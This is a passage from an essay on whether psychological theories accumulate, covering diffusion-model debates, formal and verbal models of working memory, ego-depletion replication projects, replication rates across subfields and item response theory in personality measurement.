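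Average response times were shortest at about age 20, then rose by about 0.006 seconds a year until 62, or roughly a quarter of a second in total. The drift rate, however, rose until about 30 and stayed nearly level until 60 before it fell. Caution was lowest at around 18, and non-decision time at around 15. In the harder of the two conditions, longer non-decision time accounts for about 0.09 seconds of the slowdown between 19 and 62. At the average drift rate, greater caution (wider boundary separation) adds about 0.17 seconds, so the two increases together account for nearly all of the slowdown.

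This study used one task with only 60 trials per condition, and it compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* reports an exploratory analysis of several tasks, in which the drift rate declined steadily from about age 30 to age 60. The studies agree that slower responses are poor evidence of slower thinking, but it is still unclear when the drift rate starts to fall.

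### A blind test of seventeen teams

Dutilh and colleagues tested whether modellers can tell what an experimenter changed, much as Starns and colleagues did for recognition memory. They had 20 students judge whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. On easy trials 20% of the dots moved together, and on hard trials 10% did. In some blocks the experimenters asked for speed and complained about slow responses, and in others they asked for accuracy and complained about errors. In about half the blocks, they made one direction twice as common as the other to create a bias.

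They turned the results into 14 data sets, each with two conditions that differed in ease, caution, bias or some combination of these, or did not differ at all. Seventeen teams of experts, each using a different procedure, analysed all 14 without knowing whether or how the conditions differed. For each data set, the teams judged whether ease, caution, bias and non-decision time were higher in one condition or the same in both.

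The teams got 71% of the 56 answers right on average, and the best team got 84%. A team that answered "no difference" every time would have scored 52%, because the experimenters never tried to change non-decision time and often kept the other factors the same. More complicated models did not help. Teams that used the full diffusion model averaged 73%, and those that left out variability between trials averaged 74%. The best team used an extension of EZ that allows for bias. Two teams fitted no model and instead used summary statistics and their experience of how such models behave. They also averaged 74%.

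Many of the mistakes involved caution. When the experimenters had asked for accuracy, teams with diffusion models tended to report a longer non-decision time. Teams with a rival model, the linear ballistic accumulator, tended to report that the task had become easier. In that model, separate totals for the two responses race each other without moment-to-moment noise. Its teams averaged 66%. If accuracy instructions do lengthen non-decision time, the average for the simple diffusion model rises to 83% and the rival's falls to 56%. The scores therefore depend partly on the same doubtful assumption as the earlier experiments.

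If we leave out non-decision time, almost all the teams that used diffusion models were right more than 80% of the time, and one reached 93%. Dutilh and colleagues warn that they chose this comparison after seeing the results. In three data sets, most teams missed a change in bias, but the students had shown no bias in those conditions, so there was probably no change to detect.

### Evidence from the brain

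In experiments by Michael Shadlen and colleagues, monkeys watched similar dots and reported the direction with an eye movement. While the monkeys decided, neurons in a part of the parietal cortex involved in eye movements fired increasingly fast. Their firing rose more steeply when more dots moved together, but it reached about the same level just before the eyes moved, whether many or few did. These neurons behaved much as an accumulating total with a fixed boundary would.

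The dispute is partly about how to interpret firing rates averaged over many trials. If a neuron jumps suddenly from a low rate to a high one, at a different moment on each trial, its average also rises smoothly. Researchers disagree about whether single neurons accumulate evidence or only large groups of them do. Some also think that the boundaries move closer together as time passes. Ratcliff and McKoon add that people's response times in this task have a notably different distribution from the monkeys', which makes it harder to draw conclusions about people from the recordings.

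Ratcliff and colleagues take electrical recordings from the human scalp as evidence for a narrower claim, that drift rates vary from trial to trial, as Ratcliff had assumed in 1978. In a task where people told faces from cars, researchers used the recordings to divide responses into more face-like and more car-like groups. When they fitted the diffusion model to each group separately, they found clearly different drift rates.

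### Is a good fit good evidence?

Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in 2000 that a good fit alone is weak evidence for a theory. They said it is strong evidence only if results that seemed plausible beforehand would have contradicted the theory. EZ is an extreme example because it converts three numbers into three parameters, so it fits perfectly even if the person did nothing like accumulating evidence. Its users have to check its assumptions in other ways, for example by testing whether errors take as long as correct responses.

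The full model is easier to prove wrong, because it has to match the distributions of correct and error responses in several conditions at once. Ratcliff answered the objection in 2002 with invented but plausible data that the model could not fit. Real data can also contradict the model, at least in its stricter versions. In a task that Ratcliff and colleagues describe, with letters hidden in flickering noise, a version in which only the drift rate changed could not reproduce the response times. That version seemed to work when it was fitted only to accuracy and the median response time, but its predictions for the fastest and slowest responses were wrong by several hundred milliseconds.

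Modellers can often repair such a failure by letting another parameter vary. Ratcliff and McKoon suggest that if the model fits only when non-decision time differs between conditions, one condition may involve an extra stage of processing. That may be correct, but the better fit alone does not show that the extra stage exists.

*Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* (Jones and Dzhafarov, 2014) raises a more fundamental objection. Modellers usually assume that drift rates follow a normal distribution across trials. If the distribution can have any shape, the model can fit any pattern of choices and response times. For example, suppose there is no noise and the total has to travel 0.07 to reach a boundary. A decision that takes 0.35 seconds then implies a drift rate of 0.2, and one that takes 0.7 seconds implies a drift rate of 0.1.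 A researcher could convert any set of decision times into a set of drift rates that reproduces it exactly. The same is true of the linear ballistic accumulator, so each model can reproduce the other's predictions.

In *The Falsifiability of Actual Decision-Making Models*, Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown accepted the mathematics but replied that nobody had proposed such an unlimited model in more than half a century. Ratcliff and colleagues replied that the argument applies only to models without moment-to-moment noise. In the standard model, the noise spreads out the response times whatever the drift rates are.

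These replies successfully defend the model that psychologists use. But the objection still shows that the model is falsifiable partly because it assumes that drift rates are normally distributed, which modellers treat as a technical detail. Ratcliff and colleagues point out that signal detection theory, a related model that leaves out decision time, makes a similar assumption about the strength of signals and that hardly anyone objects. This shows that the critics are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true. The scalp recordings are better evidence that drift rates vary, although they don't show that the variation follows a normal distribution.

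### What has accumulated

The core equation is still in use. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), a paper about estimating the parameters, starts from the same equation and boundaries. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) applies the EZ formulas to a new problem, using how quickly people choose to help infer how strongly they prefer one option. In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained one neural network to estimate parameters for more than 14 billion variants of this model and its relatives. This lets researchers test alternatives quickly, but it also lets them keep trying variants until one fits. The diffusion model still fits some data poorly. When people judged whether statements were true, it tended to underestimate their response times, with an average error of 110 milliseconds.

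Later versions of the model contain the earlier ones as special cases. Removing the variability between trials from the full model gives the simple model, and then making the starting point unbiased gives EZ. Adding the variability improved the fit and also explained when errors would be slow and when they would be fast. The variability matters less for measurement, and von Krause and colleagues left it out because it is hard to estimate from few trials.

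The model's parameters have a better record than most in psychology. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty* found that people who are cautious in one task tend to be cautious in others, a pattern that held in nearly all of its data sets. Non-decision time is the least trustworthy parameter, because it often changes when only caution should.

Psychologists traced the early models' failure on error times to one assumption, that every trial is identical. Laming and Ratcliff changed that assumption and kept the rest. Psychologists have had less success explaining the link between caution and non-decision time. The model may separate deciding from moving at the wrong point, or careful people may really move more slowly. To find out which, researchers need a measure of movement that does not depend on the model.

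## Working memory: competing models and shared benchmark findings

People use working memory when they add 47 and 38 without paper, holding some digits in mind while working on others. Unlike the other four candidates, research on working memory has no core equation.

Researchers disagree about the exact definition of working memory. But Lewandowsky, in *#whatWM?*, reports Klaus Oberauer's observation that they share a strong consensus about which phenomena belong to the subject. Much of the evidence comes from three tasks:

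- In serial recall, people see or hear a list of letters or digits and repeat it in order.
- In complex span, they also solve a small problem, such as a sum, after each item.
- In change detection, they briefly see several coloured squares and, after a pause of about a second, judge whether one has changed.

### Baddeley and Hitch's verbal model

In 1974, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed that working memory has several parts. In the model's classic form, one store holds speech sounds, another holds visual and spatial information, and a "central executive" directs attention between them. Baddeley and Hitch separated the parts partly because holding a short list in mind barely affected people's reasoning, while longer lists interfered with it.

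The model explains many effects. People confuse letters that sound alike, such as B and V, because they store them as sounds. Repeating "the, the, the" aloud lowers recall because it occupies the system that rehearses those sounds. But the model is stated mostly in words, and it predicts the direction of such effects much better than their size. It also left out how people remember the order of a list, so it could not predict, as formal models can, how often someone would recall the second letter in third place.

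### How a formal model recalls a list

Some early models, called "chaining" models, assumed that each item in a list reminds people of the next. They predict errors when similar-sounding and dissimilar letters alternate, as in B, K, V, R. Because B and V sound alike, people should confuse what follows them and mix up K and R. But people remember K and R about as well as they would in a list with no similar-sounding letters. In *Benchmarks Provide Common Ground for Model Development*, Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues credit this finding with ruling out chaining models and expect every new theory to explain it.

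SIMPLE, which Gordon Brown, Ian Neath and Nick Chater published in 2007, has no chains. People find a memory by how long ago it was formed, and they confuse memories of similar age. As in Weber's law, ratios matter more than differences, so memories 1 and 2 seconds old are easier to tell apart than memories 11 and 12 seconds old. The similarity of two memories is

s = (younger age / older age)^c,

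where a higher c means that people separate ages more sharply. In the basic version of the model, the probability of recalling the right item is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every item in the list, including itself.

Suppose someone hears five letters, one per second, and c is 4. One second after the last letter, the letters are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 seconds old. The first letter's similarity to itself is 1, and its similarities to the others are 0.41, 0.13, 0.03 and 0.002. These add up to 1.57, so the probability of recalling it correctly is 1/1.57, or 0.64. The table gives the probability for each letter in three situations. In the last one, the person recalls the whole list in order at one letter per second.

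| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for one letter after 1 second | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Asked for one letter after 11 seconds | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Recalling all five in order | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The first and last letters have an advantage in all three rows because they have neighbours on only one side. In ordered recall, every letter is 5 seconds old when it is recalled, so the last letter loses most of its extra advantage. The resulting curve, with a large advantage for the first item and a small one for the last, is typical of serial recall.

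The same similarities predict the errors. When the person tries to recall the third letter in order, the model gives a 44% chance of the right answer, 21% of the second letter, 18% of the fourth, 11% of the first and 6% of the fifth. People also tend to confuse neighbouring letters. The model produces all of this without a separate assumption about first items, last items or neighbours.

SIMPLE also predicts that a letter with long pauses before and after it will be easier to recall, since no other memory is close to it in age. Experiments on ordered recall mostly found no such benefit. Brown and colleagues kept the similarity rule but let people also locate items by their position in the list. If people rely only on position, the pauses have no effect. This repairs one assumption but makes the model more flexible, because researchers then have to estimate how much weight people give to time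 and to position.

### Slots or a shared resource

Formal models of visual working memory have mostly addressed how much it can hold. In a slot model, people store a fixed number of objects, usually three or four, and nothing about the rest. In a resource model, they can store every object, but less precisely as the number of objects grows.

Nelson Cowan's formula estimates the number of slots, K, from change detection. Suppose that N squares appear, and the experimenter then shows one of them again, either unchanged or in a new colour. The person has stored that square with probability K/N and then answers correctly. Otherwise, the person guesses "changed" with probability g. The hit rate H and false-alarm rate F are

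H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g

F = (1 − K/N)g.

Subtracting the second from the first removes the guesses and leaves K = N(H − F). With six squares, a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, K is 6 × 0.5, or 3. The person has stored half of the squares and, for the others, guesses "changed" 60% of the time.

Signal detection theory explains the same two rates without slots. It assumes the person has noisy evidence about every square, with d′ = z(0.8) − z(0.3) = 1.37, and says "changed" when the evidence exceeds a criterion. We can't tell from one pair of rates which account is right, because each account has two parameters and fits the pair perfectly.

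The models make different predictions when the person becomes more or less willing to say "changed". If the false-alarm rate rises to 0.5, the slot model predicts a hit rate of 1.0, while signal detection theory predicts 0.91. Applying Cowan's formula to the 0.91 hit rate would give a K of 2.5, half a slot lower than before. The dispute is therefore partly the old one about whether an ROC is straight or curved. Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues varied how often the squares changed and reported in 2008 that a slot model fitted well. Later experiments with confidence ratings found curved ROCs.

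Researchers then used a task with more informative errors, in which people pick a remembered colour from a continuous wheel. Most answers fall near the right colour, but some are spread almost evenly around the wheel. In 2008, Weiwei Zhang and Steven Luck interpreted the even spread as guesses about objects that had no slot in memory. Resource theorists replied that precision might vary between objects and trials, so that very imprecise memories look like guesses.

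### One strength instead of slots and guesses

Schurgin, Wixted and Brady (2020), in *Psychophysical scaling reveals a unified theory of visual memory strength*, questioned an assumption that both sides shared. Almost all models measured errors by distance on the colour wheel, as if equal distances looked equally different. But a colour 10 degrees from red looks much closer to red than one 40 degrees away does, while colours 120 and 150 degrees away look about equally different from red.

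Their model has three steps:

1. Researchers measure how similar people find colours at different distances, in a task that does not involve memory. Similarity falls steeply at first and then levels off.
2. Seeing a colour makes it more familiar, and also makes other colours more familiar in proportion to their similarity to it. The average boost is d′ multiplied by similarity, and noise is added to every colour's familiarity.
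3. The person picks the colour that feels most familiar.

If d′ is 2, the studied colour gets an average boost of 2, a colour with half the maximum similarity gets 1, and the many distant colours get almost nothing. There are so many distant colours that noise sometimes makes one the most familiar, and the person reports it. These errors land almost anywhere on the far side of the wheel, so they look like guesses even though the person has some memory of the colour on every trial. When d′ falls, people make more of these errors and become less accurate near the right colour. Slot models need separate parameters for these two changes.

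*Why is it so hard to remember just a few objects*, an informal account of the work, says that the idea came from applying familiarity to a continuous range of colours and noticing that similar colours would feel familiar too. The resulting model has a single memory parameter, which researchers can estimate in one task and use to predict performance in another. Luce had complained that d′ does not transfer directly to tasks with more stimuli. It seems to transfer here because the model includes the similarities between stimuli that the simpler calculation leaves out.

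Schurgin and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a fixed limit of three or four objects is no longer convincing. But their model measures the strength of a memory without explaining why strength falls as people try to remember more, so a limited resource could still be the reason.

Critics have questioned both the model comparison and the role of similarity. Henrik Singmann, commenting on a conference presentation of the model, *No distinction between 'capacity' and 'precision'* (Brady, Schurgin and Wixted, 2020), asked how far the model's advantage depended on the scoring method. The presentation used BIC, which penalises each extra parameter by the logarithm of the number of observations. With 1,000 responses, the penalty is 6.9 points per parameter, compared with 2 under the common alternative, AIC, so BIC favours a model with one parameter more strongly than AIC does.

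Ivan Tomić and Paul Bays raised a more serious objection when they measured similarity judgments and memory errors in the same people and found that the similarity curves did not predict the errors well. Oberauer compared a family of models in *Measurement models for visual working memory* (2023). The most successful combined the signal detection rule for choosing a response with a different curve for how familiarity spreads. If these results hold, signal detection theory may be right about how people choose a colour even if measured similarity does not determine their errors.

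### Decay or interference

Psychologists also disagree about why people forget things within seconds. Memories may decay with time, or other information may interfere with them. Logie (2023), in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, notes that psychologists were already debating this in the first half of the twentieth century and still are 90 years later.

Forgetting after a delay does not prove decay. In the SIMPLE example, no memory fades, but waiting ten more seconds still lowers recall of the last letter from 0.93 to 0.35 because the letters are then closer together in relative age.

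The pace of a second task affects how well people remember. Suppose someone has to solve four sums between letters they are trying to remember, and each sum takes up their attention for half a second. The sums occupy half of the time if they arrive over 4 seconds, and a quarter if they arrive over 8. People remember the letters better at the slower pace, even though they have to keep them in mind for longer. This rules out a theory in which memories decay with time alone.

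Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos explain the result with their time-based resource-sharing theory, in which memories decay while attention is on the sums, and people use the gaps to "refresh" the memories. Supporters of interference argue instead that the sums leave traces that get mixed up with the letters, and that people use the gaps to remove those traces.

To separate the effects of time and interference, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues slowed people's recall by making them repeat a word aloud between items. The extra time did little harm. Critics replied that people could still refresh their memories while speaking, but adding a task that demanded attention made little difference. In related experiments, saying several different words did more harm than saying the same word several times, as we would expect if interference causes forgetting. Timothy Ricker and Cowan, however,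 found that memory for unfamiliar visual characters got worse over several seconds even when nothing appeared in the interval.

These experiments only partly settled the dispute. Time alone explains little of why people forget short verbal lists, while what they do during the delay matters a great deal. It is still unclear whether some visual memories decay.

### Agreeing on what to explain

With so many findings, theorists can choose the ones that suit their model. *Benchmarks for models of short term and working memory* (Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2018) tries to make this harder with an agreed list of findings that every theory should explain. Its 16 authors included supporters and opponents of decay, slots and separate stores. They met for two workshops and surveyed other experts, whose answers they considered but did not treat as binding.

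To count as a benchmark, a finding had to have been replicated by other researchers, to hold across different materials, tasks and groups of people, and to have theoretical leverage, meaning that it helped researchers choose between theories. Each benchmark then received a rating of A, B or C according to how urgently a theory should explain it.

The curve showing better recall of the first and last items in a list has an A rating. Researchers first described it in the nineteenth century and have since found it in many settings. Details such as what people do after skipping an item have lower ratings. For example, someone who recalls the first item and then the third tends to go back to the second next instead of continuing to the fourth. A theory should explain why errors fall near the right position before it explains this tendency. The more recent finding that people can keep information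 for a short time without persistent neural activity has a C rating because it depends on new methods and needs more replication.

Data for many of the benchmarks are also public, so modellers can fit the same results instead of collecting their own. A separate project, OpenWMData, gathers data sets from working memory tasks and requires them to meet a standard of organisation and usability.

Two psychologists published objections to the list. André Vandierendonck thought it was too narrow because it left out many findings on spatial memory, as well as research on how people use working memory in arithmetic, reasoning and language. He also thought the selection was biased. Logie (2018), in *Scientific advance and theory integration in working memory*, argued that the ratings give too much weight to widely studied findings and could discourage work on new ones that matter just as much. He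 preferred an unranked, regularly updated collection that records which findings are consistent with which theories.

In their reply, Oberauer and colleagues defended the narrow scope. Explaining how a memory load affects reading, for example, requires assumptions about both grammar and memory, so a wrong prediction could come from either. They knew of no case in which such research had decided between theories of working memory. Artificial tasks are useful because they need fewer auxiliary assumptions.

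They conceded more to Logie, agreeing that the list contains more verbal than visual findings, partly because words were once easier to present, and that B and C findings may eventually be better at separating theories. But they worried less about discouraging discoveries than about researchers establishing one phenomenon after another until the subject becomes so complicated that everyone abandons it. This is close to Meehl's description of soft psychology. They also pointed out that no existing theory explains even the A-rated findings together, so those findings are still a demanding test.

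Logie's concern about popularity is reasonable, but an unranked collection would let theorists choose the findings that suit them. With the benchmarks, readers can at least see which findings a theory leaves out.

### Three rival theories, one set of experiments

Logie also took part in a more direct attempt to settle disagreements. It began at a conference, where he presented a poster on people who remembered digits while doing a spatial task. Making the spatial task harder did not affect their memory, which contradicted Barrouillet and Camos's theory. The three decided to run experiments together and invited Cowan to join. They and their colleagues spent the first six months agreeing on a method.

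Each group defended a different theory. Logie's multicomponent theory descends from Baddeley and Hitch's and has separate systems for storage and processing. In Barrouillet and Camos's theory, storage and processing need the same attention and have to take turns using it. In Cowan's embedded-processes theory, working memory is the active part of long-term memory, and attention can hold only about three to five items from it at a time.

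*Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reports the first four experiments. People saw or heard a series of letters, spent 10 seconds checking sums such as "5 + 7 = 11", and then recalled the letters. The experimenters had first adjusted the number of letters and sums so that each person was right about 80% of the time on each task alone. Without this step, a task might be too easy for one person and too hard for another, and laboratories with different participants could get opposite results. Two laboratories ran each experiment at the same time, and the groups registered their predictions in advance.

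A later study used a similar task with people aged 18 to 81 and told them which task to prioritise. Cowan, Belletier and colleagues (2020), in *How do scientific views change?*, summarise both sets of predictions and results:

| Question | Multicomponent | Time-based resource sharing | Embedded processes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the sums reduce memory for letters? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
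| Does remembering letters reduce accuracy on the sums? | No | Yes | Yes | Little or not at all |
| Does combining the tasks cost older people more? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are younger people better at prioritising one task? | No | No | Yes | No |

Each theory made correct predictions on two of the four questions. Cowan's and Barrouillet's theories made the same predictions about young adults, but Barrouillet's predictions about ageing matched Logie's instead.

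None of the three groups switched theories. Cowan and colleagues write that the groups' differences remained "rather entrenched", though each group made small changes and their predictions became more alike. They suspect that any group reporting the same results alone would have presented them as support for its own theory. The collaboration's main achievement was a set of results that all three groups trusted.

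It also exposed a weakness of verbal theories. The groups had to make predictions quickly and could not always record which ones followed from a theory and which they had added to fill a gap, so when a prediction failed, it was unclear how much this counted against the theory. Deriving the predictions from equations would have made this clearer. Cowan and colleagues thought it premature to formalise their theories, partly because existing computer models of the mind also conflict with one another. They do conflict, but modellers can at least check whether a prediction follows from a model's assumptions.

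Later work by members of the collaboration has been more specific. In *What affects the magnitude of age-related dual-task costs in working memory?*, the embedded-processes theory correctly predicted that two tasks would interfere. It also predicted that words in the second task would disrupt memory for other words regardless of what people did with them, but this happened only when people judged the words' meaning, not their location. The researchers attributed the failed prediction to an auxiliary assumption, that people cannot filter out words, and kept the idea of shared attention. Pougeon, Camos and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying resource sharing in working memory*, note that predictions about shared resources usually remain qualitative. They measured each person's memory and processing performance as a proportion of that person's best, which allows researchers to examine how much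 each task impairs the other.

### A partial case of accumulation

Working memory research best meets the fourth test, tracing failures to particular assumptions, when its theories are formal. Evidence from alternating lists ruled out chaining, and modellers revised SIMPLE's reliance on time because pauses gave no benefit. The revised version contains the original, as the second test requires. The three theories in the collaboration are harder to hold to either test because their supporters can adjust a verbal statement without showing what else the adjustment changes.

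The models' parameters have a mixed record of keeping the same meaning across tasks. If signal detection theory is right, K, the capacity estimate, changes with a person's willingness to say "changed", so it does not measure capacity alone. There is a better case that the d′ of Schurgin and colleagues keeps its meaning. *Memory strength as accumulated activation over time* (Robinson and Brady, 2025) sets a stricter test by using parameters estimated only from the order in which people saw items to predict the effect of repeating items.

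Working memory research has no core equation that unites it. Logie has written for the British Psychological Society that its debates "tended to multiply rather than coalesce". The field has most clearly accumulated an agreed set of findings, along with a few formal mechanisms that explain some of them. Oberauer and colleagues want a theory that derives all the main findings from the same assumptions, ideally with similar parameter values throughout. The models of serial recall and visual memory don't yet meet that standard, because they are separate theories that each cover their own tasks.

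## Effect-driven research in social and personality psychology

Most of social psychology has no equivalent of the benchmark list for working memory. A typical project starts from an idea in words, for example that willpower runs out with use. The researcher turns the idea into a manipulation or a questionnaire, predicts which group will score higher, and checks whether the difference is statistically significant. If it is, the next study usually looks for another effect, such as the same difference on a new task or in people with a particular trait. Researchers use the idea to choose experiments, but they can't derive the size of the expected difference from it.

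Gigerenzer (2024), in *Can psychology learn from the natural sciences?*, calls the statistical step the "null ritual" and, much like Meehl, objects that researchers never have to specify what their own theory predicts. Theories survive easily under these rules. Eronen and Bringmann mention a handbook that lists 83 theories of behaviour change alone. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, reports that nearly every published study in psychology confirms its hypothesis, although major replication projects reproduced only about half of the findings they tested.

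### Ego depletion from 1998 to 2025

In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues had students who had skipped a meal sit in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. Some were allowed to eat the cookies, while others had to eat radishes instead. Everyone then worked on unsolvable geometric puzzles. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes and the cookie eaters after about 19. Baumeister proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next, a state he called ego depletion. Muraven, Tice and Baumeister (1998), in *Self-Control as Limited Resource*, reported similar results with quite different tasks. For example, people who had tried to suppress forbidden thoughts gave up sooner on unsolvable anagrams.

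Hundreds of supporting studies followed. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, a 2010 meta-analysis of 198 tests from 83 studies found a medium to large effect. The average was d = 0.62, where d is the difference between two group means in standard deviations (not the d′ of signal detection theory). At that size, about 73% of people who had not used self-control would do better than the average person who had. But when other researchers corrected the same data for small studies and unpublished failures, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

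Groups of laboratories then ran the experiment together and counted every result. Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis led the first attempt, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016). Three more followed: *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), and *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025).

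| Project | Depleting task | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 23 laboratories | Responding to the letter "e" only when certain rules allowed it | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| 2021, 12 laboratories | Stroop task (naming the ink colour of a conflicting colour word) | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| 2021, 36 laboratories | Crossing out "e"s by complicated rules, or writing a story without the letters A and N | 3,531 | 0.06 |
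| 2025, 14 samples | Looking away from flashes for 30 to 40 minutes | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

The 2016 estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, which rules out a value near 0.62 for that procedure. The last result is much larger and was consistent across samples.

### Why the results did not settle the theory

Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the 2016 task, unlike earlier versions, did not first give people time to get used to crossing out every "e". Without that habit, they said, people had nothing to override when the rules changed. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, replied that people still had to resist the urge to respond to any "e" they saw. They also noted that the task was about as long as many that had produced the effect, and that all but one of the laboratories had expected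 it to work. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* doubts that Baumeister and Vohs would have questioned the task if the results had been positive.

Vohs then led a project meant to avoid this dispute. Specialists in ego depletion suggested the tasks, and the participating laboratories rated them. The manipulation seemed to work, since people in the depletion groups reported 1.64 standard deviations more effort than the control groups, though only 0.24 more fatigue. The difference in effort was far larger for the writing task (3.09) than for crossing out letters (0.46). If effort uses up a resource, the writers should have shown a larger drop in performance afterwards. But they did only 0.01 standard deviations worse than their control group, compared with 0.12 for the people who crossed out letters.

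Even this comparison is ambiguous, because the two groups had different second tasks. The writers answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has, while the others traced puzzles. The difference between 0.01 and 0.12 could also easily be due to chance. The project's preregistered rules excluded 30% of participants, and with everyone included, the overall effect rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant. Englert and Bertrams titled their response *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (2021).

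Baumeister's *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* argues that most failed replications did not really test the theory, because the researchers failed to deplete anyone. That may be true of some, but it makes the theory very hard to refute unless researchers can measure depletion without relying on the second task. Participants' reports of effort and fatigue were supposed to do this. *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion* (Mlynski, Roth and colleagues, 2025) added blood pressure, which rises with exertion. Both measures indicated that the first task had been demanding, yet performance on the second did not fall. But with about 43 people in each of four groups, the study could have missed an effect as large as the one Dang and colleagues found.

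Baumeister also argues that chance cannot explain hundreds of positive results, because it would produce just as many in the opposite direction. This argument holds only if researchers and journals publish both kinds of result equally often. In Vohs's project, which included every laboratory's result, 13 of the 36 estimates were in the opposite direction.

Positive results are no easier to interpret. Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed in 2012 that people who have exerted self-control lose interest in further effort and become more attracted to rewards, without any resource running out. As Mlynski and colleagues explain, this account and a resource account both predict that performance will drop when nothing is at stake and recover when people are paid. The large effect in 2025 therefore supports both, along with the everyday idea that people get tired or bored after half an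 hour of a dull task. Mlynski and colleagues hoped to distinguish the two accounts by using blood pressure to measure effort, because only the resource account implies that people who have exerted self-control must try harder than others to earn the same money. But payment raised effort equally whether or not people had done the demanding first task, which neither account predicted.

The resource account has changed too. After experiments showed that payment could restore performance, Baumeister concluded that people conserve their willpower before it runs out. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) describes this revision, adds a link to blood glucose, and says that researchers have now established that the effect replicates. Revising a theory in response to evidence is reasonable, but none of the revisions specifies how much willpower a task uses or how quickly that willpower returns.

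This gap became obvious when Vohs and colleagues needed a predicted effect size for their statistical analysis. They used 0.30, roughly halfway between the 0.62 of the 2010 meta-analysis and the 0.04 of the 2016 replication. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as under that prediction. However, the prediction came from two earlier results, so a defender of the theory can reject it without giving up any part of the theory.

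Even a crude rule would have made the results more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that the effect is proportional to the time spent on the first task. If 35 minutes produces an effect of 0.33, then 8 minutes of crossing out letters should produce about 0.08, and 5 minutes of writing about 0.05. Vohs's small effects would fit the theory, but the 2010 average of 0.62 would not. An effect that large would require more than an hour of effort, and many of the earlier tasks were about as short as the one used in 2016. A defender of this rule would have to reject either the rule or the older results.

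### Replication rates in different fields

Ego depletion is only one case, and critics chose it partly because it was famous. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated a broader sample of 100 studies from three leading journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. Replications were significant for 25% of effects in social psychology (14 of 55) and 50% in cognitive psychology (21 of 42).

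Experimental design partly explains this difference. Effects shrank by similar proportions in both fields, to about half their original size on average, but the original cognitive effects were larger. Cognitive psychologists also more often tested the same people in every condition, which removes differences between people from the comparison. Most of the cognitive studies did not test formal theories, so their higher replication rate does not show that formal theory makes findings more reliable.

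Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi (2023) covered far more of the literature in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers over the past two decades*. They trained a machine learning model on the text of papers whose replication results were known, then used it to score the replicability of 14,126 others. The average score was 0.37 for social psychology, 0.42 for cognitive psychology and 0.55 for personality psychology. Experiments scored lower than other kinds of study. The scores are predicted from the papers' wording, not measured by replication, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, they suggest that social and cognitive psychology are closer than the 2015 results imply, and that personality psychology is more replicable than either.

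### Personality research has reliable findings

*How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?* (2019), by Christopher Soto, provides more direct evidence about personality. Soto tested 78 published links between the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness) and outcomes such as job performance and relationship satisfaction. He preregistered his predictions and used large samples, with a median of about 1,500 people. The results were significant in the expected direction for 87% of the links, and the links were typically 77% as strong as in the original studies.

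Eronen and Bringmann complain that psychology has too few robust phenomena. This fits ego depletion quite well, but personality psychologists have dozens of robust regularities and still lack a widely used formal account of what produces them. For example, conscientiousness could correlate with success at work because conscientious people work harder, choose different jobs or make a better impression on their managers, and the correlation is compatible with all three explanations.

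The Big Five personality traits come from factor analysis, a mathematical method that finds groups of questionnaire answers that tend to go together across people. But knowing that people who keep tidy desks also tend to arrive on time does not explain how any one person comes to do either.

Some researchers have tried to model the process. In 2015, William Revelle and David Condon described personality with equations in which situations strengthen a person's tendencies to act, and acting on a tendency weakens it. In their model, traits are differences in how quickly a tendency grows, so a sociable person's wish to talk would build up faster at a party. Stephen Read and colleagues had simulated traits with a neural network in 2010. Both are formal theories, which the field mostly lacks, but researchers have not derived Soto's 78 links from either.

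### Formal work in these fields, and effects outside them

Measurement is where personality psychology has its strongest formal tradition. Item response theory gives the probability that a person will agree with a questionnaire item, or answer a test question correctly. In a common version,

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's level on the trait, b is the level at which agreement reaches 50%, and a is how sharply the item separates people. Someone one unit above b agrees 73% of the time if a is 1, and 88% if a is 2. If a is the same for every item, the equation reduces to a model that Georg Rasch published in 1960. Researchers have kept and extended this mathematics for more than half a century, so the area passes at least two of the tests of accumulation.

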